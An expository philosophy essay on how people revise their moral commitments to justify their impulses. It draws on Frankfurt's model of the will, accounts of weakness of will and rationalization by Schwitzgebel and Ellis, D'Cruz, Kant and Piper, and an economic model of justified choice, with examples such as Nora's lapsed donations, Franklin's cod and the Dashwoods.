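# Rationalization and false autonomy: how people revise their commitments to justify their impulses

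## Self-government by reflection, and a way to pass the test without it

Autonomy means self-government. An agent is autonomous when she herself, and not merely some force within her, settles what she does. Immanuel Kant used the word to mean giving oneself the moral law, and political theorists use it for a person's standing to have others respect her decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes both from personal autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself and pursue one's own course, often regardless of whether that course is moral.

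A person can fail to govern herself, even though she is not divided into ruler and ruled as a country is. People say truthfully, for example, that they acted in spite of themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a theory of autonomy has to distinguish influences that undermine a person's authority over her actions from those that merely play a part in her decisions. Brainwashing and addiction are standard examples of undermining influences, though philosophers disagree about what makes them so.

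Since the 1970s, many philosophers have held that a choice is a person's own when she can step back from the desire that moved her and, on reflection, endorse it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to two American philosophers, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. It adds that other people may hesitate to honour a decision that goes against the person's own values, but have more reason to protect one that fits her values, even if they would never make it themselves.

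But when a person's desire conflicts with her standards, she can either restrain the desire so that she acts as she approves, or keep the desire and change her standards. Changing a standard is sometimes right, because the old one was bad. Other times she drops it only because she wants what it forbids. She then passes the test of reflection, but it is doubtful that she has governed herself.

### Frankfurt's model of the will

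In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Animals have desires, and some appear to deliberate, but only human beings seemed to him to want to have, or not to have, particular desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from it. A second-order desire is a desire about one's first-order desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants not to want it.

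Frankfurt uses the word "will" narrowly, to mean the desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would if she acted. A desire that only inclines her to act is not her will. An intention is not her will either, since she may firmly intend one thing and then do another because a conflicting desire is stronger.

Frankfurt next describes a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it and may even make sure that he cannot. His second-order desire therefore has no bearing on what he wants his will to be. By contrast, a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that actually gets him working has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, because he wants a certain desire to be his will.

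Frankfurt considers such volitions essential to being a person. He calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he never asks whether he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

Three drug addicts illustrate the model. All have the same physiological condition, and none can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. By forming that volition, he identifies himself with the desire to refrain, which in Frankfurt's terms means he takes it as his own instead of regarding it as alien. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not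 his own, although the craving is plainly a desire of his.

The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants. Frankfurt takes freedom of the will to be the freedom to have the will one wants. He writes that a person exercises it in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions". The unwilling addict lacks it because his will is not the one he wants, and the wanton lacks it because he has no second-order volitions for his will to conform to.

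The willing addict's will matches his volition, but full freedom of the will also requires that if he had wanted a different will, he would have had it, as Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a short teaching handout. The willing addict fails this condition because the craving would move him whatever he wanted, so his will is not free. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will. The desire moves him because he is addicted and also because he wants it to, and by wanting this he has made the will his own. He may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

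Frankfurt sets few requirements for second-order volitions. They need not express a moral view, and he places no essential restriction on their basis. In a footnote he allows that a person may form them capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. He also remarks that people deceive themselves about their second-order desires as readily as about their first-order ones. The number of orders has no limit in principle, since a person could ask whether she wants her second-order volition, and so on. Frankfurt says she ends the series by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires, a step he defended further in later replies to critics.

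Other philosophers have kept the general picture but changed what does the endorsing. Gary Watson replaced Frankfurt's higher-order desires with the agent's judgments about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman added her longer-term plans. The term "higher-order commitment" covers all of these. It means any principle, policy, value or desire by which an agent judges which of her desires should move her. An impulse is a desire to do something, considered before the agent has judged whether to act on it. It need not be sudden or base, so even a wish for a quieter street that lasts ten years can be an impulse in this sense.

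### Two versions of Nora

For years Nora has believed that people should give a tenth of their income to those in need, and she has done so. Then she gets a pay rise and sees a larger flat she would like, but it would cost her the whole rise plus the money she gives away. At first she disapproves of acting on her desire for the flat. Within a month she believes that people have obligations only to their families. She cancels her donations, signs the lease and feels at ease about it. If a friend asked whether she was content to let her desire for a better home decide the matter, she would say yes and mean it.

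Suppose first that an argument changed her mind. A colleague argued that duties to help grow out of shared life and mutual dependence, and that she has no such ties to strangers. Nora raised objections, thought about the replies over some weeks, and concluded that her objections failed. The pay rise may have prompted her to think about money, but she would have accepted the argument even if it had cost her money. If her brother had been ill and the new principle had required her to spend a fifth of her income on his care, she would have found the argument just as good and paid for his care.

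Now suppose Nora adopts the new principle because she wants the flat. Her colleague makes the same argument in the same words, but she had heard it years before and thought it weak. This time the old objections do not come to mind, or they strike her as pedantic, and she is glad to have the matter settled. If she had needed to support a sick brother, she would have kept looking for a flaw until she found one. She sincerely believes the new principle and can defend it as fluently as she could in the first version.

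In both cases, Nora ends up wanting, valuing and approving of the same things, so anyone who met her after she had moved in and asked only about these would get the same answers.

The first story is a case of genuine revision, in which the agent changes a higher-order commitment because of reasons that bear on whether it is sound. The second is a case of self-serving revision, in which the agent changes the commitment because the new one permits what she already wants. She may then be in a state of false autonomy, in which she endorses her conduct only because of that revision. People usually reach this state through rationalization. The word sometimes just means explaining an action by its reasons, but here it has its critical sense of a biased search for justifications that is driven by something other than their merit and ends in accepting one.

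These definitions depend on what caused the change, not on whether the new commitment is sound. A genuine revision can end in error, because honest people can accept bad arguments, and a self-serving one can arrive at a sound principle by luck. A self-serving revision also need not be selfish, since the impulse might be a wish to spare someone pain, and the agent might drop a severe principle simply because it stood in the way. Motives can also be mixed. The two stories are the ends of a range, and a real Nora might hold her new view partly because of the argument and partly because of the flat.

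Benjamin Franklin makes fun of himself in his *Autobiography* with a real example. On a voyage from Boston, his ship lay becalmed off Block Island and the crew caught a great many cod. Franklin had resolved not to eat animal food. Like the writer Tryon, whom he followed, he considered taking fish unprovoked murder, since no fish had done people an injury that justified killing it. But he had once loved fish, and the cod smelt very good coming out of the pan. He wavered between principle and inclination until he remembered seeing smaller fish inside the stomachs of larger ones. If fish ate one another, he reasoned, he might eat them. He dined heartily, and afterwards returned to vegetables only now and then. He concludes that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, since reason lets one "find or make a reason for everything one has a mind to do".

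Franklin's new reason does not answer the one he gave up. Tryon objected to eating fish because they had done no harm to people, and what a cod eats has no bearing on that. The smell was new, but Franklin had presumably known for some time what large fish eat.

Nora's case is harder to interpret, and Frankfurt's 1971 definitions do not distinguish its two versions. If in both she could have stayed in her old flat had she wanted that desire to prevail, then in both she has the will she wants and acts freely. The versions differ in how her will and her volition came to match. The unwilling addict tries to bring his will into line with his volition, whereas in the second version Nora's volition came into line with a desire she already had. Frankfurt does mention a person who feels a lack of freedom because she knows that the match between her will and her volitions is "only a happy chance" and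 not her own doing, but Nora has no such feeling in either version.

Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt raise the question of whether it matters how a person secures the fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the strictest versions of the endorsement view as holding that neither the origin nor the content of a person's higher-order attitudes affects whether she is autonomous. On these versions, how she secures the fit does not matter. Calling the second Nora's autonomy false means rejecting that answer, which requires an argument.

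### How this differs from weakness of will

People usually associate giving in to temptation with a different failing, weakness of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), the standard definition is free and intentional action against one's better judgment, meaning the agent's own view of which option is best overall. In Donald Davidson's version, the agent does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better.

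A weak-willed Nora signs the lease while still believing that she ought to give the money away, and so breaks her commitment. If she reflects, she disapproves of the desire that moved her, so she fails the test of endorsement and knows that she does. In the second version, Nora no longer holds the principle by the time she signs, so she breaks no commitment and Davidson's third clause is false of her.

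Franklin follows the story of the cod with one about his employer, Keimer, a great glutton whom he persuaded to join him in giving up meat. They kept it up for three months, and Keimer suffered grievously. He finally ordered a roast pig, invited Franklin and two women friends to share it, and ate the whole of it before they arrived. Franklin says only that Keimer could not resist the temptation, and mentions no new reason for eating meat. This looks like plain weakness, though we cannot tell from the story what Keimer believed he ought to do as he ate.

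Philosophers use the term "weakness of will" in different ways. Richard Holton has argued that ordinary speakers use it to mean giving up a resolution too readily, whatever one judges best at the time. May and Holton, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, later tested the ordinary concept by experiment and concluded that it is a looser cluster, not fully captured by either Holton's definition or the definition of weakness of will as acting against one's best judgment. In Holton's sense, the second Nora might well be weak-willed, provided she had once resolved to keep giving when temptation came. Alison McIntyre, who works with Holton's definition, distinguishes people who break a resolution while still judging that they should keep it from people who give up both the resolution and the judgment. She calls the latter case rationalizing weakness of will, and it is closely related to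 self-serving revision.

It may also be the more common kind. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) reports Holton's view that temptation often corrupts a person's judgment rather than simply overpowering it. When a smoker who has resolved to stop lights up, she has often changed her mind about that cigarette, and she typically does not think she ought not to smoke it.

Aristotle draws this contrast in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he compares the person who lacks self-control with the intemperate person. They may do the same things, but the person who lacks self-control acts against his own choice and tends to regret it, while the intemperate person is convinced that he should pursue the pleasures he pursues and has no regrets. Aristotle says that the principle, which he calls the best thing, survives in the person who lacks self-control, and that vicious people are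 unaware of their vice. He thinks lack of self-control is curable and intemperance is not, and he likens the first to epilepsy, which comes in fits, and the second to dropsy, which is continuous.

Like Aristotle's intemperate man, the second Nora has no regrets. But he is convinced because of the sort of person he is, whereas she held the opposite conviction a month ago, had kept it for years at some expense, and lost it when she saw a flat she liked.

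## How a commitment is rewritten to fit an impulse

Nora could not have given up her principle simply by deciding to. Nearly all philosophers of belief agree that when a person consciously deliberates about what to believe, she can settle the matter only by considerations that she takes to bear on its truth. *Rationalization as performative pretense* (D'Cruz, 2014) supports this point by quoting Richard Foley's remark that a million dollars for believing that the earth is flat would give you a good economic reason to believe it, but would not persuade you that it is. Nora knows that her liking for an apartment has no bearing on what she owes to strangers, so she cannot treat it as a reason to change her mind. Her liking can still influence which reasons occur to her and how hard she tests them.

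### What makes a justification a rationalization

On a simple definition, a person rationalizes a claim when she believes it, tries to justify it so that it will look rational to herself or others, and comes to accept some justification as her grounds, but her belief has very different causes. The self-serving Nora, who changed her mind because she wanted the flat, fits this definition. She cites her colleague's argument about shared life, but she believes its conclusion because she wants the flat.

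The definition also seems to fit people who have done nothing wrong. A mathematician may believe a theorem on a hunch and then look for a proof. When she finds one, she cites it as her grounds, although the hunch caused her belief. We could exempt her because the proof now helps sustain the belief, so her grounds are among its causes. But bad justifications can come to sustain beliefs in the same way. In a year, Nora may have repeated her colleague's argument so often that it sustains her belief and would continue to do so if she lost the flat. Comparing the causes of her belief with its grounds would then no longer show that she had rationalized.

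Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, look instead at how the person searched for her justification. In their sense, someone rationalizes when a factor with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, leads her to favour a conclusion and then biases her search for reasons to accept it. Her final justification does not include that factor.

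One of their examples is Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once and says nothing. She thinks the seller must be a fool and shouldn't be selling papers if he can't count. She tells herself that she has been overpaying anyway, because a couple of the papers she bought last week were wet, and that surely almost everyone keeps the money when a mistake goes their way. If she had seen another customer get the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong to keep it. Because she wants the money, she is drawn to the conclusion that she may keep it and is content with poor reasons for it.

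Strictly speaking, Dana rationalizes a belief. On this account, to rationalize an action or a desire is to rationalize a belief about it, such as the belief that the action was permissible. The same should be true of higher-order commitments, so Nora rationalizes the belief that only her family has a claim on her.

Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often harmless. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study by an ice cream makers' lobby which finds that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader who expects a flaw, and accepts the first likely one on fairly light evidence, has reasoned backwards from her conclusion. But she had good grounds for distrusting the study, so she is not rationalizing. The mathematician is not rationalizing either, as long as her hunch does not make her careless about the proof. Nora is in a worse position because she accepted her colleague's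 argument after a biased search, no matter how firmly that argument supports her belief today.

The same two philosophers propose two tests for rationalization. First, if a rationalizer had lacked the justifications she gives, she would have stayed about as confident, either by finding others or by no longer trying to justify herself. Second, without the preference, she would not have thought those justifications good enough. Dana's reasoning shows both signs. The tests are only aids to diagnosis, because each can mislead. A strongly biased person may have to abandon her conclusion when she can find nothing plausible to say for it, and a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds an argument that would have convinced her even without the preference.

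Rationalization also comes in degrees. A person might lean slightly towards a view on its merits but become moderately sure of it because she would like it to be true. Schwitzgebel and Ellis hesitate to call this slight overconfidence full rationalization, though they see no sharp line between her case and Dana's.

### Whether the rationalizer believes what she says

Dana and Nora both seem to mean what they say. Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't count a deliberate lie as a rationalization, because they require the person to accept, at least for a time and in some weak sense, that her reasons support her belief. Philosophers disagree about whether she usually accepts this more fully.

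*Self-Deception Unmasked* (Mele, 2001) explains self-deception without assuming that people intend to deceive themselves. According to the summary in D'Cruz (2014), *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, Mele starts from the fact that people who test a hypothesis try to avoid harmful mistakes. They require more evidence for a hypothesis when wrongly accepting it would harm them more than wrongly rejecting it, and less evidence when it would harm them less. If Nora wrongly concludes that she owes strangers a tenth of her income, she gives up the flat for no reason, whereas strangers bear most of the loss if she wrongly concludes that she owes them nothing. So she will want a great deal of evidence for the first conclusion and rather little for the second. D'Cruz reports that psychologists have described a similar pattern, in which people tend to ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome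 claims and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones.

Philosophers call this motivated reasoning, because a wish for a certain conclusion affects how the person seeks and weighs evidence. On Mele's account of self-deception, she really does come to believe what she wanted to believe. Her evidence must favour the truth over her false belief, but she need not know the truth deep down. His definition covers only people who end up with a false belief, whereas someone who revises a commitment self-servingly can arrive at a sound principle by luck. But the same biased handling of evidence could produce either result, and in both cases the self-serving Nora fully holds her new commitment.

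D'Cruz thinks this account misses what is distinctive about rationalization. A person who tests a hypothesis in a biased way is still trying to find the truth, but a rationalizer has usually settled on her conclusion before she starts. Because she only goes through the motions of inquiry, she is more like someone pretending than someone who believes.

His main example comes from the second chapter of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father to help his stepmother and half-sisters, and he intends to give the three sisters £3,000. His wife Fanny objects that he would be robbing their little boy, that half-sisters are hardly relations, and that his father was probably light-headed when he asked. John remembers that his father named no sum, and he halves the gift. He then considers paying their mother £100 a year instead, but Fanny objects that people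 with annuities never seem to die. He comes to think that a present of £50 now and then would be ample, since the women will keep no carriage and hardly any servants. By the end he is sure that it would be unnecessary, and perhaps improper, to do more for them than a good neighbour would.

Some of these reasons, such as the women's low expenses, have nothing to do with what John promised. The boy's interests are relevant, but they matter less than his parents suggest. Other reasons are hard to check, such as the claim that people with annuities live long. D'Cruz notes that the couple still have to work to reach their conclusion, and contrasts them with a woman whom the philosopher Adam Elga described. She granted that good studies were evidence against astrology, but said that she still believed in it because believing made her happy. A rationalizer would never say that, because she needs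 a plausible story, and she may fail to find one.

Yet D'Cruz also holds that the Dashwoods know their reasons are inadequate. They are not stupid, and Austen clearly means us to blame them, which would make no sense if they were simply deluded. He adds that when somebody exposes one of your rationalizations, you feel you knew all along it was flimsy. But a person cannot reach a belief through reasons she knows are inadequate, so he concludes that the Dashwoods are acting as if their reasons were sufficient. They are somewhat like method actors, except that they never decided to act and do not notice they are doing it.

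If he is right, the self-serving Nora does not quite hold her new principle. She has an attitude that functions as a belief in most circumstances, but she might drop it if the stakes rose or an honest friend questioned her closely. A meat-eating student of D'Cruz's once argued that vegetarianism was immoral because wild plant-eaters would starve if humans ate only plants. Another student ended the argument by asking, "Is that really what you think?" If that question would also stop Nora, then she still holds her old view of what she owes, and her case is closer to ordinary weakness of will than it first seemed.

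The evidence for this hidden knowledge is not strong. The feeling of having known all along may be hindsight. We blame careless drivers for dangers they never noticed, so we can blame the Dashwoods without supposing that they saw through their own reasons. D'Cruz himself ends by accusing rationalizers of culpable negligence for not attending to the fact that they are pretending. He also allows that pretence can turn into belief. John might feel genuine outrage if anyone accused him of breaking his promise, and a chronic rationalizer without honest friends may end up deluded. Even if many rationalizations begin as pretence, some end in conviction, and only these lead to false autonomy, because Nora can sincerely endorse her conduct only by a standard she has come to hold.

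### Kant on weakening the duty and elevating the desire

Nora could have broken her principle without revising it, as Franklin's employer Keimer apparently did when he ate the roast pig. Kant's explanation for why people revise their principles instead is that they cannot bring themselves to renounce morality. He thought that every human being, even the worst, feels respect for the moral law, and that nobody can ignore conscience forever. Someone who will not give up what she wants therefore has a strong motive to persuade herself that it is compatible with her duty.

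Kant describes the result in a passage of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that Wehofsits examines in *Passions* (2020). People recognize the commands of duty, which come from reason and are unyielding, but they also feel the opposing weight of their needs and inclinations, whose full satisfaction they call happiness. This conflict produces what Kant calls a natural dialectic, "a propensity to rationalize against those strict laws of duty". People question whether the laws are valid, or at least whether they are pure and strict, and where possible adapt the laws to their wishes.

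Nora could deny that her duty is valid by deciding that nobody owes strangers anything. Or she could accept the duty but deny that it is strict, by deciding that giving a tenth is an ideal for years when she can spare it. The second may be more tempting because she can still think of herself as someone who believes in giving.

Kant's word for rationalizing is *Vernünfteln*, which contains the word for reason, *Vernunft*. Sticker (2021) stresses in *Rationalizing (Vernünfteln)* that, for Kant, reason is the source of morality but also enables people to justify their transgressions to themselves and gives them an interest in doing so. Frankfurt's wanton judges none of his desires, so he has nothing to rationalize.

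Wehofsits argues that Kant also describes a method that leaves the duty unchanged and makes the desire seem morally acceptable. She finds it in his discussion of the passions in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798). By a passion he means a lasting inclination, such as a craving for power, that a person consistently puts before her other reasons for acting. She exploits a likeness between what she craves and something that morality approves. For example, every human being may expect a certain respect from others. A man with a mania for honour wants much more, namely that other people think little of themselves beside him. But both are claims to esteem, and by treating them as the same he can regard his craving as proper pride.

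A person with a passion for freedom, who simply wants nobody to stand in his way, may come to think of himself as a champion of freedom, although the moral idea of freedom would also protect other people from him. Wehofsits gives the modern example of abusers who control their partners, or even attack them, and justify it to themselves as care and protection.

Someone who weakens her duty ends up with a different principle, which an old friend might notice, but someone who elevates her desire can still recite her old principle word for word. On any single occasion, she may have only misjudged what a commitment covers, without revising it. But if she always counts a craving for rank as self-respect, then "self-respect" has changed meaning in her deliberations, and her commitment to it now permits what it used to forbid.

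Kant thought that the justification did more harm than the desire alone. He wrote that passions are mostly incurable because the patient does not want a cure. Wehofsits connects this with rationalizing, because a person who sees her craving as a justified aim can hardly recognize it as something to correct. Kant is milder about avarice, and he names no moral idea that a miser could use to dignify his hoarding. Wehofsits reads him as finding avarice less dangerous because the miser makes so little effort to justify himself, though she traces his leniency to an eighteenth-century tendency to think better of money-making.

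Kant also held that the deception never fully succeeds. The person's conscience keeps troubling them, and they respond with new justifications. Wehofsits finds this tragic because the motive is largely good. A person who didn't care about having a clear conscience wouldn't need the justifications. But the claim that conscience always keeps troubling us depends on Kant's belief that respect for the moral law is universal. Without that belief, we can still accept his account of people who want to be decent, but we can't be sure that Nora still feels uneasy in her new flat.

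### Piper on pseudorationality

In *Pseudorationality*, the American philosopher Adrian Piper gives a more general explanation, which does not assume that everyone respects the moral law. She argues that people rationalize because they have to make sense of their experience, including their experience of themselves.

In her account, making sense of a thing means recognizing it as an instance of some concept. This requires two kinds of consistency. Horizontal consistency requires a person to conceive of everything they experience at a given moment as free of contradiction. Vertical consistency requires a person who applies a narrower concept to a thing to also apply the broader concepts it implies. Anyone who recognizes something as red, for example, must be able to recognize it as coloured. The facts themselves may be inconsistent, as when a person has contradictory desires, but the person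 has to conceive of them as if they were consistent.

The most general concept a person applies is that of an experience of her own. Unless she can see what happens as something she is experiencing, and as depending partly on her own nature, she cannot set out to change it, and so she cannot act. Piper infers that a disposition to keep experience intelligible, which she calls literal self-preservation, underlies every other motive. As an example, she imagines a large, grey, prickly, shapeless thing mooing on a New York street. A passer-by who had no idea whether it was a sculpture, a plant or a hallucination would be briefly unable to think or act. To escape that state, the passer-by might accept a far-fetched explanation or stop noticing the thing.

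Piper concludes from this example that someone who cannot classify one thing cannot, at that moment, classify anything else. That is hard to accept, since a pedestrian baffled by one thing can still recognize a taxi. But her account of rationalization depends only on the weaker claim that people are uncomfortable with what does not fit and will try hard to make it fit.

Whether something fits depends on what a person already thinks. Many people are personally invested in a favourite theory of their experience, meaning that they identify with it, get pleasure or security from it, and would be anxious without it. Piper contrasts a dogmatist, who takes the world to be just as her theory depicts it, with someone who holds her theories tentatively. When an anomaly turns up, the tentative person revises her theory with some regret, whereas the dogmatist feels personally attacked.

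A person's conception of herself is also a theory, which includes the qualities she thinks she has and the principles she thinks govern her behaviour. So her own conduct can be an anomaly, and a more threatening one than any strange object in the street, because it puts her agency in doubt. Suppose Nora thinks of herself as generous but is about to stop giving to people in need so that she can have more room. By vertical consistency, if everyone who does that is selfish, then she is selfish. By horizontal consistency, she cannot think of herself as both generous and selfish in the same matter.

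Piper (2008), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, describes three ways out, using the example of a person who considers herself fair and sympathetic but spreads damaging and unfounded gossip about people she dislikes. The gossip may resort to denial, in which she fails to recognize what is there to see. She sincerely says that she never did it, or that it did no damage. In dissociation she admits the behaviour but puts it outside herself. She is neurotic, she says, and turning people against those who threaten her is a reflex that she cannot control. (Frankfurt's unwilling addict says something similar of his craving, with more excuse.)

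Rationalization, in Piper's narrower use of the word, means applying a concept too broadly or too narrowly. The person magnifies the features of a thing that fit the concept and plays down the rest. The gossip classes her conduct as harmless speculation in confidence, or argues that everyone gossips and that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Nora can likewise let her donations lapse without thinking about it, blame a frantic housing market for a decision that was not like her, or decide that providing a good home is the truest kind of generosity.

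This is hard to apply to Nora, because Piper's rationalizer tries to accommodate the awkward fact without seeming to revise her theory. Nora openly gives up her principle, which makes her look more like the tentative person who changes her mind when the facts demand it. But she may be invested in the idea that she lives by her principles, rather than in this particular principle. If so, breaking the principle would threaten that idea, and she can protect it by giving up the principle first.

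Piper agrees with Mele, against D'Cruz, in rejecting the familiar view that a self-deceiver secretly knows the truth. She argues that people must be able to make sense of something to believe it, and that denial, dissociation and rationalization prevent them from doing so. Her example is Sigismond, the hero of André Pieyre de Mandiargues's novel *The Margin*. On a trip to Barcelona, he glimpses a few lines of a letter from home, about a woman who has thrown herself from a tower. He leaves the letter on his hotel dresser and wanders the city for three days before he reads that his son has drowned and his wife has killed herself. In Piper's reading, he did not secretly know the truth during those days, because he thought of himself as a man whose wife adored him and could not reconcile the letter with that self-image.

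She also holds that self-deception always protects a flattering view of oneself. On her account, a selfless cult member who explains away all the evidence against the cult is deluded but not self-deceived. By that standard, a self-serving revision need not involve self-deception. For example, someone who drops a severe principle only because she cannot bear to see a friend suffer may not be protecting a flattering view of herself.

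Piper argues that valuing self-knowledge highly makes self-deception more likely, even though self-knowledge might seem the natural cure. Most people, she observes, take comfort in thinking that although they are not perfect, they at least know what they are doing wrong. Weakness of will leaves that comfort intact, since the weak-willed person knows her motives and her obligations and sees that she has fallen short. Someone who prizes self-knowledge would be humiliated to discover that she did not even see her fault, so she has a stronger motive than other people to keep herself from seeing the evidence.

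She must also hide from herself that she is avoiding evidence, because noticing it would force her to give up her claim to self-knowledge. She therefore has to regard her evasions as honesty and insight, which takes energy, an inquiring mind and a good grasp of the facts. Her habit of self-examination helps her hide the evasion. Someone who cared less about knowing herself could admit that she probably just wanted the flat.

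This affects the test of endorsement, which relies on reflection. Piper notes that philosophers from David Hume to John Rawls have recommended vivid reflection on the relevant facts in a calm moment. But a self-deceiver has already restricted what she counts as relevant, so for her such reflection is "an occasion for pseudorationality, not an antidote to it". Piper suggests that people instead attend to whatever makes their stomach sink or their throat tighten, and test their view of themselves against that. She calls this policy epistemic audacity.

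She supports these claims with argument and a novel, but they are partly claims about how people behave, which only observation could settle. Some people who value self-knowledge may have become used to embarrassment and learned to bear it well. Still, her argument gives reason to doubt that Nora could clear herself by thinking harder, especially if Nora is proud of how hard she thinks.

### Four ways to rewrite a principle

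Nora's old principle was that people should give a tenth of their income to those in need. She could rewrite it in at least four ways to permit the flat.

Nora can narrow the scope of her commitment, as she does when she decides that people are obliged to help only their own families. Narrowing a principle is often right. Someone who believes in keeping promises may come to see that a promise made at gunpoint does not bind her, because she did not give it freely, and that is what normally makes a promise binding. The Nora who listened to her colleague with an open mind reasons in the same way. She thinks that if duties to help come from sharing a life with people, they are owed only to those people.

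Nora can keep the wording of her principle but change what one word means. If she counts anyone whose home is too small as "in need", she is in need herself and can pay her tenth to her own landlord. This stretches the concept in the way Piper describes. But people also discover that they have been using a word too narrowly. A donor who had thought only of hunger might realize that a well-fed person with an untreated illness is also in need, and she would be right to redirect some of her money to such people.

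Or she can add an exception, say for any year in which she moves house. Franklin made this kind of exception for his cod. Some exceptions are justified, since a principle that required Nora to go on giving after she had lost her job would be a bad one. An exception is more suspicious when a person makes it for herself but would refuse it to others, as Dana does with her $20. Even so, people sometimes notice a legitimate exception only once it applies to them, since a healthy person may never have asked whether the sick should have to keep up their donations.

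She can also leave the principle unchanged and rank another value above it. She may say that giving is important but a stable home is more important. This is where a desire is most likely to rise in rank in the way Wehofsits describes, so that a wish for more space becomes a duty to provide. But anyone with more than one value has to rank them when they conflict. If Nora had spent her tenth on a sick brother, she would also have ranked something above giving to strangers, and few people would accuse her of rationalizing.

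The Dashwoods do most of this in one conversation. Fanny redefines relations to exclude half-sisters. John gradually reduces "help" from £3,000 to some neighbourly kindness, and both of them put their son's future convenience above the needs of four women. John never says that he is breaking his promise, and he thinks, or pretends to think, that he is keeping it.

Nora narrows her principle at the same point and for the same stated reason in both versions of her story, so the narrowing alone does not show that she is rationalizing. The tests that Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose are more informative because they concern what she would have done in other circumstances. The self-serving Nora thought her colleague's argument was weak when no flat was at stake, which is good evidence that she would have rejected it again if she had not wanted the flat. If the argument had never come up, she would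 probably have tried to make an exception or rerank her commitments, whereas the honest Nora would have kept giving.

But the self-serving Nora might also have kept her principle of giving, and let someone else have the flat, if she had found no argument she could take seriously. Even she could have found it ridiculous to make an exception for people who move house, or to define need so that it included herself.

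## When the need to justify a choice restrains it: a formal model and the role of resolutions

Even the self-serving Nora might have kept giving if she had found no argument for stopping that she could take seriously, so her need for a justification can hold her back as well as help her. The economists Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) describe this restraint formally in *Rationalization*. They start from a 1908 paper by the Welsh psychoanalyst Ernest Jones, who wrote that everyone feels a need to give a connected and logical account of himself. They note that this need can affect what people choose only if people sometimes fail to meet it. For example, a manager who could profit from fraud may refrain because he can't think of a convincing story that would make it legitimate.

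### Choosing the best option one can justify

The economists call their decision maker Dee. She has a preference ordering, which ranks all the options by how much she likes them, and a set of rationales. A rationale is a story she can accept about which options are better than others, and it may differ from her preferences. Dee can justify an option on a menu if at least one of her rationales ranks it above everything else on that menu. From a menu B, she chooses the option she likes best in J(B), the set of options on B that she can justify.

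The economists say that Dee "rationalizes" any option in J(B), but "justify" is the safer word here because they do not mean that her search for a rationale was biased.

Kellogg Insight's *Rationalization in Decision Making* (2009), a summary of an early version of the work, illustrates the model with a story. Dee is about to leave the office early to celebrate with her friend Sally, who has a new job. Then Kathy, a coworker, calls from the hospital and says she would like visitors. Dee tells Sally that work is pressing and stays at the office.

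Suppose that Dee would rather see Sally than work, and would rather work than visit Kathy. She has two rationales. The first is that her work is pressing and comes before everything else. The second is that work can wait, and that visiting a sick colleague is better than celebrating with a friend, which is better than working. Before Kathy calls, Dee's only options are seeing Sally and working. She can justify seeing Sally by the second rationale and working by the first, and she chooses Sally. After the call, she can also visit Kathy in the hospital. That visit is now the best option under the second rationale, while working is still the best under the first. Dee can no longer justify seeing Sally, so she has to choose between working and visiting Kathy, and she prefers to work.

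This switch is inconsistent with ordinary preference maximization. Someone who always picks her favourite available option may switch to a new option when it appears, but its appearance never makes her switch from one old option to another. If Dee preferred Sally to work before the phone rang, she should still prefer Sally afterwards.

Dee's need for a justification keeps her from spending the evening with Sally, but it does not make her behave well. Kathy still has no visitor, and Dee has told Sally that work is pressing, though she was happy to leave it a few minutes earlier.

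We could explain any behaviour if we had enough freedom to invent hidden rationales. Cherepanov and colleagues limit that freedom by keeping the set of rationales the same for every menu. So if Dee can justify an option on a large menu, she can also justify it on any smaller menu that includes it, because a rationale that ranks it above all the other options still does so when some of them are removed. But adding options can make a choice unjustifiable. In their example, Dee may be able to justify killing someone if her only alternative is to die, but not if she could also prevent any death.

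This lets an observer infer Dee's preferences from her odd choice. She chose work when all three options were open, so she could justify it then, and therefore also when the only alternative was Sally. She chose Sally anyway, so she must like Sally better. More generally, let us say that x beats y if Dee chooses x from a menu that includes y, but chooses y from a larger menu that contains everything on the first. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that her choices fit the model, with a consistent preference ordering, exactly when this relation never runs in a circle. So x must not beat y while y beats x, and no longer chain may return to its starting point.

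Any set of choices among three options passes this test, so choices can fail it only when there are at least four. Suppose that Dee could also go away for an extravagant weekend, and that with all four options open she chooses Sally. Then she could justify Sally among the four, and so also among the original three, where she chose work. That would mean she prefers work to Sally, but her earlier choices showed that she prefers Sally to work, so no set of rationales could explain her choices.

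Yet people might well choose like this, since an evening with Sally could seem quite modest next to an extravagant weekend. The economists mention a similar case from Amartya Sen, of a person who finds it hard to take the most comfortable chair in the room but can take the second most comfortable as long as the best one is there. Their model excludes cases like these, where a larger menu makes an option easier to justify. That is a real gap, since people often excuse what they do by pointing to something worse they might have done.

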